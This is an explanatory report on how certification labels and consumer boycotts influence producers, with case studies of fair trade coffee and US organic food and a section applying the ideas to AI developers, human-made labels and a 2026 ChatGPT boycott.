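# Certification marks and consumer boycotts as levers on AI development practices

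## How labels and boycotts are meant to change what companies do

A certification mark is a sign, usually a small logo, that companies may put on their goods if they meet the published standard of the organisation that owns it. Fair trade and organic labels are familiar examples. A consumer boycott is a refusal to buy from a company to make it change its conduct. Both aim to influence producers through their customers, and campaigners often turn to them when the practice they object to is legal or happens in another country. Most of the experience with them comes from food, fishing and clothing. Since 2024, authors' associations and nonprofit groups have tried them on artificial intelligence. There are now labels for books written without AI and badges for models trained only on licensed works, and in 2026 campaigners launched a boycott of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI.

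### Qualities that buyers cannot see

Buyers can judge some goods before paying, such as a shirt, and others only by using them, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. The paper's typical example, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), was the repair shop. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part, or replaced it at all. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) summarizes the 1973 argument as a claim that sellers of such services persistently tend to prescribe more than the customer needs, even in a competitive market.

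Labels deal with a related problem. Someone buying a tin of tuna may want fish from boats that did not harm dolphins, but she cannot tell from the tin or the taste whether she got it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes this kind of credence good from the kind a mechanic sells, and includes organic food and low-emission electricity along with the tuna. AI products have many qualities of this sort. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples how extensively a company tested a system and whether it followed its stated ethical principles in building it. Outsiders cannot discover either without inside information.

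If buyers cannot tell a carefully made product from a careless one, they will not pay more for it. The careful producer then bears the extra cost, gets the ordinary price, and has a reason to stop being careful. A label that buyers trust is supposed to fix this, but how much it can be expected to help is less clear. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers of credence goods under sixteen sets of rules. Obliging sellers to supply adequate quality made the market work much better. Letting buyers verify what they had received, or track how a seller had treated them before, did little. Competition lowered prices, but without the obligation it did not make the market more efficient. The results carry over to labels only loosely, because the experiment modelled sellers who, like mechanics, know better than buyers what the buyers need, whereas someone buying tuna mainly lacks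 information about how it was caught. But a label also relies on verification and does not oblige companies to join, which is some reason for modest expectations.

### What the law asks of a mark

An ordinary trademark distinguishes its owner's goods from everyone else's. A certification mark, as the U.S. Code defines it, is one "used by a person other than its owner". The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* section gives four grounds on which the owner can lose it:

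- The owner does not control who uses the mark.
- The owner makes or markets the goods that the mark certifies.
- The owner lets others use the mark for some purpose other than certifying.
- The owner discriminates, refusing to certify someone who meets the standard.

The owner of a certification mark may advertise the scheme but may not sell the certified goods. According to the law firm Finnegan, an owner that both set a standard and sold goods under it would compromise the standard. A publisher that prints its own "no AI" logo on its books is therefore making an advertising claim rather than certifying them, a distinction that matters to the groups that have tried to register human-made marks.

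Campaigners may not like the rule against discriminating, because it stops a certifying body from turning away a company that meets the written standard, even one the body thinks behaves badly. A mark's influence therefore depends on what its standard demands. None of the four grounds for cancelling a mark concerns that, so an owner could keep a mark that certified something trivial, provided it did so consistently.

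Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), a company may display a voluntary label about environmental or social qualities only if a public authority set the label up or it is backed by a certification scheme that meets certain requirements. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and interested parties in writing them, admit every trader able to comply, and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, must monitor compliance. The directive took effect on 27 September 2026, according to Clancy (2026) in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, stated in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU have very weak verification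 or none.

### The parts of a scheme

A working certification scheme has a standard, an auditor, some way of tracking goods from the certified producer to the shop, and a procedure for withdrawing the mark from producers who fail an audit, since otherwise the mark would not show that they meet the standard. The standard has to describe what the producer must do in terms that an auditor can check on a visit. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent people who gather their own evidence and do not rely on the applicant's documents alone. They also want failure to substantially harm the applicant's reputation or business.

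Shoppers know least about how certified goods are tracked. *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), guidance from ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, sets out options from strict to loose. A company can keep the goods of each certified farm separate all the way to the shop, or mix certified goods only with other certified goods. It can also mix certified and ordinary goods and keep accounts of the amounts, which is called mass balance. For example, a factory might blend one tonne of certified cocoa with every two tonnes of ordinary cocoa. If it accounts for each batch, it may label a third of its output as certified, or label all of it as containing 33% certified cocoa. In looser versions, a company need only balance its accounts across a whole site or group of companies, over as much as a year, so a given bar may contain no certified cocoa. Under certificate trading,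 the loosest option, certificates are traded separately from the cocoa itself. ISEAL's *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025) adds further variants.

The loose models come close to cheating buyers who care what is in the bar. Buyers who care about the farm have less reason to object, because the farm is no worse off if its cocoa ends up in someone else's chocolate, provided the extra money reaches it. The main drawback of loose tracking is that it makes errors and fraud harder to find. ISEAL notes that auditing gets weaker as the accounting moves from the batch to the site and from the site to the group.

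### The producer's sum

Whether a producer joins comes down, to a first approximation, to an inequality:

*price premium × quantity sold under the label > cost of compliance + cost of audit*

The price premium is the extra amount that buyers pay for a labelled product over a comparable unlabelled one. According to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, the premium on organic food must cover costs that include different farming methods, processing, transport, keeping organic goods apart from others, and certification. Certification is often a small part of the total, and for large organic growers in California the fees generally came to less than 1% of operating costs.

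Suppose a cooperative grows 100,000 kilograms of a crop. The label brings a premium of $0.20 a kilogram, meeting the standard costs $9,000 a year, and the audit costs $3,000. If the whole crop sells as certified, the cooperative earns $20,000 in premiums against $12,000 in costs and gains $8,000. If buyers take only a fifth of the crop under the label and the rest sells at the ordinary price, it earns $4,000 in premiums. Its costs are still $12,000 because it had to farm all of its land to the standard, so it loses $8,000. It would need to sell 60% of its crop under the label to break even.

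Over-certification means certifying more output than buyers will take under the label, and researchers have measured it in fair trade coffee. Besides causing the first cooperative's loss, it can keep the label from changing farming practices. A second cooperative next door that already met the standard before the label existed would pay only for the $3,000 audit, so it would come out $1,000 ahead even if only a fifth of its crop sold as certified. It would join and the first would stay out, so the label would have a member and sales without either cooperative changing how it farms.

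The inequality leaves out an important case, in which large buyers refuse uncertified goods. The USDA Economic Research Service reported this of most large food processors and grain traders dealing in organic crops. A producer without certification then loses the whole sale, not just the premium, so a label can be worth having even when it brings no visible premium.

### Two ways a boycott can hurt

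A boycott needs no standard or auditor. Campaigners name a company and ask people to buy elsewhere until it changes. The most obvious way a boycott can work is by reducing sales. Suppose a company makes $50 million a year in profit, spread evenly across its customers, and giving in would cost it $10 million a year. If 2% of customers leave, it loses $1 million a year, so on lost sales alone it should wait for the boycott to end. More than a fifth of its customers would have to leave and stay away before giving in became cheaper.

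The other way is through the company's reputation. News of a boycott reaches investors, employees, business clients and regulators, many of whom never bought the product, so the number of people who stop buying matters less than the attention they attract. This should affect famous brands most, and suppliers that shoppers haven't heard of hardly at all. It also makes boycotts difficult to judge by sales, since a boycott can work while sales hold steady, or reduce sales without changing what the company does.

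In a buycott, people buy from a company to reward it. Asking people to do this is easier than asking them to go without a product, but it doesn't directly pressure any company. The money goes to a company that already behaves as the buyers wish, and other companies have a reason to follow only if they notice the sales they are missing. A certification mark is in effect an ongoing buycott in favor of companies that meet its rules. Customers who leave one company for a rival are boycotting the first and rewarding the second, and whether this does any good depends partly on whether the rival behaves better.

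### Telling whether anything changed

Judging a label or a boycott means measuring three things: take-up (who joined, and how much of the market they make up), changed practice (what producers did differently as a result) and changed outcome (whether the people, animals or places the scheme exists to help ended up better off). A scheme can do well on one and fail on the next. Cihon and colleagues call it symbol-substance decoupling when the label does not match what the company does, and means-ends decoupling when the company complies faithfully but the intended benefit does not follow. Take-up is by far the easiest to count, so schemes are likely to emphasize it in their publicity.

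It is hard to measure how much a label changes what producers do, because those who join differ from those who do not. Some, like the second cooperative, already meet the standard. Others join because they have the worst reputations and most need the badge, and they get in if the audit is lax. Selection can therefore make a label look better or worse than it is. In California, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, large organic growers were much more likely to get certified than small ones, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified farms there would partly compare big farms with small ones. The same problem may affect some of the better evidence for certification in general. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, more often had environmental management practices in place, and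 firms with those practices performed better. But well-run firms might show the same pattern even if the certificate had no effect.

To measure the effect of a label or boycott, researchers need the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this, so they estimate it from a comparison group. Suppose that farms about to join a labelling scheme spray pesticide six times a season and their neighbours ten times. A few years later, the members spray five times and the neighbours nine. Neither the members' reduction of one spraying nor the gap of four between the groups measures the scheme's effect, because the neighbours also cut back by one and the gap existed before the scheme began. The best estimate of the effect is zero. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, so a study that assigns the label by lottery,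 where possible, deserves more trust.

Leakage, the shift of a harmful practice from certified producers to uncertified ones, can also distort the comparison. For instance, a company might certify its old fields and clear forest for new ones that it leaves out of the scheme. The certified land improves while the uncertified land gets worse, so a researcher who uses the uncertified land as the comparison group will credit the label with a large success even though the total harm has not fallen.

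### Developers and deployers

It is fairly clear whose conduct a coffee label covers, but an AI product involves two kinds of company. The developer trains the model and decides which texts, pictures and recordings to use, whether to pay for them, what to pay the people who label data, how much testing to do, and when to release the model. The deployer uses the model in its own products or work and decides whether to use AI at all and for which tasks, whose model to buy, whether a person checks the output, and what to tell customers.

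A licensed-data mark certifies the developer's decisions, which the deployer who buys the model has to take on trust. The costs of certification also differ between a developer and a farmer. A farmer can convert one field and see how it sells, but a developer that has already trained a model on unlicensed works cannot certify part of that model. It would have to train another one and pay for that before it had any customers, though it could then spread the cost over any number of them.

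A human-made mark indicates that a deployer, such as a publisher or studio, chose not to use AI. It affects developers only through lost sales, and only when the deployer would otherwise have paid for a model. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer, since it trains its models and sells ChatGPT to the public. People who cancel a ChatGPT subscription therefore withdraw money directly from the company that makes the training decisions.

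## Fair trade coffee

Fair trade is a certification scheme that aims to raise the incomes of farmers in developing countries. It began in 1988, when a Dutch church organisation created a label in response to low coffee prices. The label was called Max Havelaar, after a fictional character who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in the Dutch colonies. Groups elsewhere copied the idea, formed an umbrella association in 1997 and launched a common mark in 2002. By 2016 more than 1,400 producer organisations in 73 countries had joined, representing over 1.6 million farmers and workers, and almost half of the farmers grew coffee. The world price of coffee varies widely, so the label is worth a lot in some years and little in others. Economists have used this variation to measure the label's effects.

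### How the scheme pays farmers

Small coffee farmers join Fair Trade through a cooperative, which must be democratic and transparent and must not discriminate among its members. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) reports that members must also work toward using less of certain fertilizers and pesticides. An inspection company, FLO-CERT, visits before issuing a certificate, which usually lasts a year, and again before renewing it. Exporters and importers who handle the coffee need certificates too.

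The cooperative may then sell coffee on fair trade terms to any certified buyer it can find. The buyer must pay the market price or a guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher. It also pays a community premium, a fixed sum per pound for projects that the members choose by vote, such as schools, clinics, scholarships or water treatment. From 2011 the minimum price was $1.40 a pound for the standard grade, and the community premium was $0.20, of which at least five cents had to be spent on the quality or productivity of the coffee. When the market price was $1.00, a fair trade sale brought $1.60, or 60 cents more than an ordinary sale. When the market price was $2.00, the difference was only 20 cents, so the minimum price in effect insures the cooperative against a slump. *'Made in Dignity'* (Baland, Duprez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum was $1.80 by 2023.

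The labour rules mainly concern plantations with many employees. They forbid child and forced labour, protect collective bargaining and require at least the regional minimum wage. But much of the world's fair trade coffee comes from smallholders, who hire pickers for the harvest. *The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018), a review of research on many schemes, found that labour standards do not seem to cover small farmers' workers consistently.

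Certification was free until 2004, and cooperatives have paid for it since then. Three Costa Rican cooperatives paid between $5,800 and $8,000 in their first year and between $3,800 and $5,100 a year afterwards. Certification allowed them to sell on fair trade terms but did not guarantee a buyer.

### Certified mills in Costa Rica

In Costa Rica, farmers take their coffee cherries to a mill, which removes the pulp, dries the beans and sells them. A national coffee institute registers every sale. Dragusanu and colleagues studied all 329 mills in its records from 1999 to 2014, 24 of which held a fair trade certificate at some point.

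They first interviewed four certified cooperatives to learn which cooperatives join fair trade. Many cooperatives run farm supply shops, and certification would stop them from selling some pesticides, so those that earned the most from these products were less likely to join. Interviewees also tended to describe fair trade as something producers turned to when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. If that is right, comparing certified and uncertified producers would understate the label's benefits, because those who join were already having more trouble selling their coffee.

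Fixed effects deal with part of this problem. A mill fixed effect compares each mill with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between mills, such as good management. A year fixed effect removes whatever affected all mills in the same year, such as a frost in Brazil. But something else might have changed at a mill just as it joined, such as hiring a better manager or winning a contract with Starbucks. So the researchers also used the nine years in which the price floor was binding, meaning that the market price was below the guaranteed minimum. A better manager should help a mill every year, while the minimum price helps only in a slump, so an advantage that certified mills gain only in slump years probably comes from the label.

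In those years certified mills' export prices improved by about 7.5 cents a pound relative to other mills', on an average price of $1.47. Certified mills also earned more, and they took in about a third more coffee because members brought them cherries that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to close in a given year, a large effect given that only about 5% of mills closed each year. When the market price was above the minimum, the researchers detected no gain, although the community premium should have produced a small one. They attributed this to weaker mills joining.

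### From one cent to 0.11 cents

The next calculation measures how much of the promised price the mills received. Define the gap as the minimum price plus the community premium, minus the market price, and count it as zero whenever the market price is above the minimum. The researchers estimated

*export price = mill baseline + year baseline + a × certified + b × certified × gap*

where *certified* is 1 for a certified mill and 0 otherwise. Suppose a certified mill sells a share *s* of its coffee on fair trade terms and the rest at the market price. Its average price is then the market price plus *s* times the gap, so *b* should equal *s*. A mill that sold everything as fair trade would gain one cent for each cent of gap.

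The estimate of *b* was 0.11. With a gap of 60 cents, the average certified mill would get about 7 cents more per pound. Taken literally, the estimate means that certified mills sold only 11% of their eligible coffee as fair trade, and that over-certification affected the other 89%.

The 11% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to almost a quarter. Dragusanu and colleagues note that errors in measuring the gap would push the estimate down. The four cooperatives they interviewed said they had sold 80%, 53%, 40% and 10% of their coffee as fair trade in the previous year. This is a small sample, and prices were high that year, which makes fair trade coffee easier to sell. Still, the true share seems more likely to be above 11% than below.

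### Owners, traders and pickers

To study incomes, the researchers used a national household survey covering 2001 to 2009. The survey does not record who belongs to a certified cooperative, but farmers nearly always use a mill in their own canton, or district, because coffee cherries spoil within about a day. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each canton's coffee exports that came from certified mills, which averaged 9%, and tracked incomes as that share changed.

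Farm owners, who make up a third of the people working in coffee, earned 2.2% more at the average level of certification than they would have with none. Intermediaries, the 6% who transport, store and trade the coffee, earned 2.6% less, though they still earn far more than the owners. About a tenth of the owners' gain came at the intermediaries' expense, and the rest came from the minimum price. Hired labourers and pickers are 61% of the sector and its poorest group, with incomes of about $1,600 a year, and the researchers found no gain for them.

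It is unsurprising that pickers gained nothing, because under the rules the higher price goes to the cooperative and its members, and the members decide how to spend the community premium. Pickers would benefit only if the members chose to share.

The 2.2% estimate is uncertain too. It is based on 943 surveyed farm owners, and in the main version of the analysis it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. It also implies that owners would earn roughly a quarter more in a canton where certified mills handled all the exports, a large gain for a label that raised export prices by 6 to 9% over the same years. Profit can grow faster than the price because a farmer's costs don't rise with it, but the true effect may well be smaller.

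Schooling did not improve, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the community premium on it. Coocafé, a group of cooperatives, reports giving scholarships to 2,598 students and money to 240 schools. Enrolment did not rise among the children of owners or pickers, or among other children in the same cantons. Nearly all young children in Costa Rica already attend school, so their enrolment could hardly rise, and some scholarships may go to students who would have stayed in school anyway. High-school enrolment fell by about 7 percentage points among intermediaries' children, probably because their parents had lost income.

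### Why joining may not pay

De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, offered an explanation for over-certification, and argued that it should eventually cancel out the benefit. Any cooperative that meets the standard can join, and nobody limits the total. By one estimate, small producers who could qualify are able to grow about seven times as much coffee as fair trade buyers take. If joining pays, more cooperatives join, the same orders are spread over more coffee, and each cooperative sells a smaller share of its crop on fair trade terms. This continues until joining is no longer worth it on average, when the two sides of the producer's inequality are equal:

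*share sold as fair trade × expected price advantage = certification cost per pound*

The economists estimated that certification costs 3 cents a pound. When the market price is above the minimum, growers' only advantage from selling coffee as fair trade is the community premium, which was 10 cents a pound at the end of the period studied. The share of certified coffee sold as fair trade should therefore settle at about 30%. The share falls further if growers expect a bigger advantage.

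The economists tested this on the 1997 to 2009 records of a large association of Guatemalan cooperatives. The association could legally sell all of its coffee as fair trade, but it never sold more than 28% of it that way. Better coffee sells for more with or without a label, so the economists had to separate the label's effect on price from that of quality. They compared prices within single deliveries that the association had split, selling part as fair trade and part as ordinary coffee in the same month. Other methods gave similar results.

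At the bottom of the coffee slump, from 2001 to 2003, the fair trade label added about 60 cents a pound to a market price of about 61 cents. Sellers with a choice would have sold as much as possible as fair trade, yet the share of certified coffee sold that way fell as low as 13%. Averaged over all certified coffee, the label added only about 10 cents a pound. After the market price rose above the fair trade minimum, the share recovered to 27% in 2008 and 2009, a little below the predicted 30%.

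Over the whole period the association received an average of 115.0 cents a pound. The economists calculated that it would have received 110.7 cents without the label and 135.4 cents if it had sold everything as fair trade, so it captured about a sixth of the possible gain. Its prices varied almost exactly as much from year to year as they would have without the label, whereas selling everything as fair trade would have cut the variation by more than half.

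After certification costs, the average benefit was 2.5 cents a pound, though the association lost 1.2 cents a pound by taking part from 2005 to 2009. For a typical grower with about 2,100 pounds of coffee a year, 2.5 cents a pound is about $53 a year, or about $20 if growers receive the same share of it as they do of the ordinary price.

### Comparing the two countries

De Janvry and colleagues describe the expected benefit to producers as "close to zero", and Dragusanu and colleagues report that farm owners' incomes rose, but the two results are closer than they sound. The Costa Rican gain of 2.2% on an average owner's income of $2,432 is about $54 a year, which is near the top of the Guatemalan range. This is an average over all owners, including those outside the scheme, so members probably gained more.

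In the Costa Rican household survey, the minimum price was above the market price almost continuously until early 2008. The free-entry argument allows for gains in such years, as long as losses in years of high market prices offset them, so a gain measured mostly during a slump doesn't refute it.

The disagreement is about fees. Costa Rican cooperatives paid an average of $2 per member per year, while a typical Guatemalan grower's share, at 3 cents a pound, would be about $63. The difference is probably due to the size of the cooperatives, because fees rise more slowly than output. The typical cooperative in the Guatemalan association delivered about 94,000 pounds a year, roughly the crop of three dozen typical growers. A fee of $4,000 at $2 per member implies a cooperative of two thousand. The 2014 draft of *Fair Trade and Free Entry* put the renewal cost at 3.1 cents a pound for an average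 cooperative but 1.3 cents for an association that certified as a single body. At the lower cost, the loss of 1.2 cents a pound from 2005 to 2009 becomes a gain of about half a cent.

Free entry explains why the gains are small better than it explains why they should vanish, since the last cooperative to join may break even while a large one, with lower costs per pound, keeps something. Even so, if entry is free, campaigners who persuade more people to buy fair trade coffee will mostly bring in more cooperatives, without doing much for the income of each. Tighter entry rules could protect the gains of existing members, but they would shut out other growers who are just as poor, and a rival label could admit those growers. Fair Trade USA, the American certifier, left the international body at the end of 2011, saying it wanted to extend the benefits to millions more people.

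### What shoppers pay for

Certified cooperatives are short of buyers, so shoppers' response to the label matters. In a 2006 survey, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for fair trade coffee. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers actually buy in 26 stores of a large grocery chain in New England.

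The two coffees in the experiment, a French roast and a cheaper blend, were already certified, but the bins gave shoppers little sign of it. For four weeks, the bins in each store carried a clear fair trade label. For another four, they carried a label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name. The researchers chose the order at random. Using a label in both periods rules out the possibility that sales rose only because a new label attracted attention. With prices unchanged, the fair trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance, so many of the extra buyers may have switched from other coffees.

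In a second experiment the researchers raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, or 8 to 9%, and added a sign saying that the higher price supported fair trade. Sales of the blend fell by about 30%, and many of its buyers seem to have moved to the one other coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of the French roast held steady, even though in past promotions a 1% change in a coffee's price had changed its sales by about 4%. But the estimate for the French roast is imprecise, and a loss of around an eighth of its sales would also fit the data.

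Some shoppers will pay extra for fair trade coffee, and more will choose it when it costs the same as other coffee. Neither automatically helps growers. The importer owes the minimum price and the community premium whatever the shop charges. At the time of the experiment the premium was 10 cents a pound, and nothing in the rules required the rest of the extra dollar to go to a cooperative. Before the experiment, the chain had charged no more for these coffees than for similar uncertified ones. This suggests that a shop or supplier can absorb the cost of the label, and that fair trade sales are limited partly by how many certified coffees shops choose to stock.

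### Evidence from other crops and countries

Oya and colleagues pooled the results of 43 quantitative studies published between 1990 and 2016, and used 136 qualitative studies to work out why the results differ. The studies covered many labels and crops, but about half concerned Fairtrade and 38% coffee. To combine results in different currencies and units, the researchers divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small.

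| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price received | 4 | +0.28 | 0.06 to 0.47 |
| Income from the certified crop | 10 | +0.22 | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| Total household income | 8 | +0.13 | −0.06 to 0.32 |
| Wages of hired workers | 8 | −0.26 | −0.46 to −0.06 |
| School attendance | 5 | +0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |

Fair trade raises prices and income from the certified crop, but the evidence neither establishes nor rules out a small rise in total household income. The qualitative studies suggest several reasons why the gain doesn't clearly carry over. Cooperatives often sell only a small fraction of their crop as certified, fees and extra labour use up some of the higher price, and local elites sometimes control the community premium. Families also have other sources of income, so a modest gain on one crop makes little difference to the total.

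The result for wages is probably less alarming than it looks, because one research team produced four of the eight studies, and without those four the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Either way, nothing in the review suggests that certification raises pickers' pay, which agrees with the Costa Rican result. The finding on school attendance seems to conflict with the Costa Rican result, but Oya, Schaefer and colleagues report in *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes*, a summary of the same research, that attendance rose significantly in Africa and not in Latin America or Asia.

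All of these comparisons could mislead if the label also affects growers who don't join. Baland and colleagues examined this possibility with a mathematical model in January 2026. In the model, consumers spend a fixed share of their income on food from poor countries. Those who choose labelled food pay more and get less, which leaves more unlabelled food for everyone else and lowers its price. The lower price benefits consumers and hurts growers outside the scheme. If this happens in practice, comparing members with non-members overstates the label's benefit, just as leakage does. The effect is probably small so far, because a small labelled sector changes prices little in the model, and fair trade had just over 3% of the American retail coffee market around the time of the supermarket experiment.

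### Higher incomes or different farming

Some labels pay farmers to grow a crop differently, but De Janvry and colleagues point out that fair trade aims to raise producers' profits, so it can succeed even if a grower changes only who buys the coffee. This is close to what happened in Costa Rica, where the clearest change in growers' behaviour was that they took more of their cherries to the cooperative's mill when the price was good.

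The rules require some changes in farming, particularly in pesticide use. But neither the Costa Rican nor the Guatemalan researchers measured what growers sprayed or how they treated their land, and Oya and colleagues left environmental results out of their review. The effect is probably limited because the cooperatives that stood to lose the most pesticide sales were the least likely to join. The community premium could also change farming over time. Coope Llano Bonito, a Costa Rican cooperative, used it to hire a full-time agricultural technician.

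Of the outcomes in the review, yields come closest to measuring farming practices. The few studies of Fairtrade that recorded yields found smaller harvests per hectare on certified farms. But many fair trade farms are also certified organic, and giving up synthetic fertilizers and pesticides can reduce yields on its own.

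## Organic food

Fair trade rules deal mainly with what farmers receive for a crop, and organic rules with how they grow it. To sell food as organic, farmers must give up genetically engineered seed and most synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, in the hope that a higher price will cover the cost. In the United States, private groups created the organic label, and the federal government later took it over and prohibited sellers from using the word "organic" without meeting the standard.

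### From private labels to a federal standard

Private organisations, most of them nonprofits, began writing organic standards in the early 1970s, and some states started certifying farms in the late 1980s. Rawson (2003) explains in *Organic Foods and the USDA National Organic Program* that these bodies agreed on the principles but differed in the details, which caused problems for the industry. Shoppers encountered several definitions of "organic", and companies that made food from many ingredients struggled when their suppliers followed different standards. Government inspectors would not allow organic labels on meat because no federal standard existed. Organic trade groups therefore asked to be regulated, and Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990.

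The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then took ten years to write the standard. Its first draft, in 1997, would have allowed genetic engineering, irradiation and the use of sewage sludge as fertilizer. The department received 275,000 responses, mostly complaints that the draft blurred the line between organic and conventional farming, and dropped all three. Rawson attributes the delay partly to a lack of money and partly to the department's other work. The department also served conventional farmers and was trying to persuade the European Union to accept genetically modified American crops.

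The US organic standard took full effect in October 2002. The Department of Agriculture accredits private and state certifiers, who inspect farms and processors for a fee. Land qualifies only after three years without prohibited substances. Farms that sell less than $5,000 of organic produce a year need no certificate but must still follow the standard.

A public standard protects the word "organic" better than a private one could, but it also gives lobbyists a single place to weaken it. In February 2003, a last-minute amendment to a spending bill let producers give livestock non-organic feed and still sell the meat as organic. Congress repealed the amendment in April.

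### Sales and acres

Organic sales in the United States rose from about $1 billion in 1990 to $7.8 billion in 2000. They reached $76.6 billion in 2025, according to Organic Trade Association figures in The Packer's *OTA reports $76B in Sales of Organic Products*. That total includes goods such as clothing and supplements. Organic food accounted for $70.1 billion, or 6.1% of the food market, according to NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026).

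Some of the recent growth in organic food sales is due to inflation. In 2023 dollars, sales peaked at $68.4 billion in 2020 and fell to $63.8 billion by 2023, according to *Organic Situation Report, 2025 Edition* (Raszap Skorbiansky, 2025). Prices have risen further since then, so sales in 2025 were probably still below the 2020 peak in real terms.

Certified land grew from 1.8 million acres in 2000 to 4.9 million in 2021, or 0.6% of the country's cropland and pasture. Argus, a private data company that collects its figures from certifiers instead of farmers, put the 2021 total at 9.1 million acres, or 1.2%. Both figures are far below organic food's share of food sales, because organic food costs more, the United States imports a lot of it, and fruit and vegetables, which earn a lot per acre, make up much of the market.

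USDA's survey found 10.9% fewer organic acres in 2021 than in 2019, mostly because of a drop in pasture and rangeland. *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%* (Good, 2026) reports that the 2025 survey found a further 2% fall in acreage, although the number of certified operations rose by 3% and farm sales by 28%. The sales figure does not separate higher prices from larger harvests. *New estimates show the first decline in California's organic share of cropland* (Butterfield and Galt, 2026) estimates that only 4.5% of cropland in California, the leading organic state, was organic in 2022, against a state target of 20% by 2045.

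### Why farmers did not follow the shoppers

In the early 1990s organic farmers, like fair trade cooperatives, often could not find enough buyers and sold organic crops on the ordinary market. A decade later, buyers were the ones facing shortages. *Emerging issues in the U.S. organic industry* (Greene, 2009) reports a survey covering 2004 in which 44% of the companies that process and distribute organic food said a needed ingredient or product was in short supply, and 13% could not meet demand for at least one of their products.

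Soybeans show why farmers might hold back even when the premium is large. Greene gives average yields and prices for 2006, from which the revenue per acre follows:

| Soybeans, 2006 | Conventional | Organic |
|---|---|---|
| Yield (bushels per acre) | 47 | 31 |
| Price per bushel | $5.48 | $14.64 |
| Revenue per acre | $258 | $454 |

Organic soybeans cost up to $6.20 a bushel more to grow, including the cost of converting the land, and sold for $9.16 more, which left the average organic grower about $3 a bushel ahead. But a farmer in the three-year transition bears most of the costs of organic farming and usually has to sell at the conventional price. If the yield fell immediately to the organic average, an acre would bring in about $170, a third less than before. The costs in the producer's inequality therefore come first, and the premium starts only in the fourth year, if it still exists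 by then. The premium shrank in 2007, when conventional soybean prices rose sharply.

Delbridge, King and colleagues noted in *Risk and Red Tape* (2017) that research on Midwestern farms generally found organic crops more profitable than conventional ones, and asked why so few farmers switched. Part of the answer is that farmers usually sell grain to an elevator, a facility that stores and cleans it, and in 2014 only 287 of the country's 8,783 elevators could take organic grain. Until 2011, farmers could not insure organic crops at organic prices. Organic farmers also have more paperwork and must keep their crops apart from conventional ones, and some have neighbours who think organic farming is irresponsible. Certified farmers already have the buyers and the know-how, so it is unsurprising that farms with other certified land owned 80% of the cropland in transition to organic in 2021.

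Imports made up much of the shortfall in domestic supply. The United States is a top exporter of conventional corn and soybeans, yet by 2016 it was importing about $160 million of organic corn and over $250 million of organic soybeans a year. Of the 27,000 farms and companies certified to the American standard in 2007, about 11,000 were abroad. American acreage therefore understates how much farming the label affects, though some certified foreign fields may have been farmed the same way before.

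### Farmers who leave

Farmers can also give up certification, and there were 40,585 fewer certified acres in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of just under 1%. Acres U.S.A., a magazine for organic and ecological farmers, reported the reasons that several certifiers gave:

- 40 to 50% of the farms that left were no longer farming organically.
- 30% had gone out of business.
- 11% found certification too expensive or the paperwork too heavy.
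- 20 to 25% gave no reason.

The largest group is the least informative because it doesn't explain why those farms returned to conventional methods. Carolyn Dimitri, an economist at New York University who reviewed the published research, found that some farmers could not find markets or earn the profits they expected, some struggled with the new methods, and some had bad experiences with inspectors. Most who leave do so within five years of converting, often in the third year.

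Sources disagree about how much the paperwork matters. Delbridge and colleagues cite surveys in which farmers who gave up their certificates often named it as a main cause. Many participants in a National Organic Coalition webinar, covered by Acres U.S.A., thought that people overstate its role and instead blamed prejudice against organic farming in rural areas. The coalition promotes organic farming, so the participants had some reason to prefer an explanation that did not fault the label.

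### How much of the growth the label caused

Greene credits the federal programme and its label with part of the growth in demand but does not estimate how much. The national totals cannot show this either, because the standard took effect across the whole country at once, leaving no states without it for comparison.

Growth rates over time give little obvious evidence that the label expanded the market. Certified cropland more than doubled between 1992 and 1997, before there was a national standard, then took eight years, from 1997 to 2005, to more than double again. Sales grew by about 23% a year in the 1990s and about 13% a year from 2000 to 2008. Industry analysts attributed the earlier growth to shoppers' worries about chemical residues and to more shops stocking organic food.

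But growth usually slows as a market gets bigger, and it might have slowed more without the standard. Farmers also knew from 1990 that a federal standard was coming, so some may have converted early. The best argument for a real effect is that supermarkets and large food manufacturers need ingredients from many suppliers who all mean the same thing by "organic", and a single standard gave them that. General Mills, Kellogg's and Wal-Mart were all in the market by 2009. The federal label probably helped a market that was already growing to reach ordinary supermarkets, but it probably doesn't account for most of the growth.

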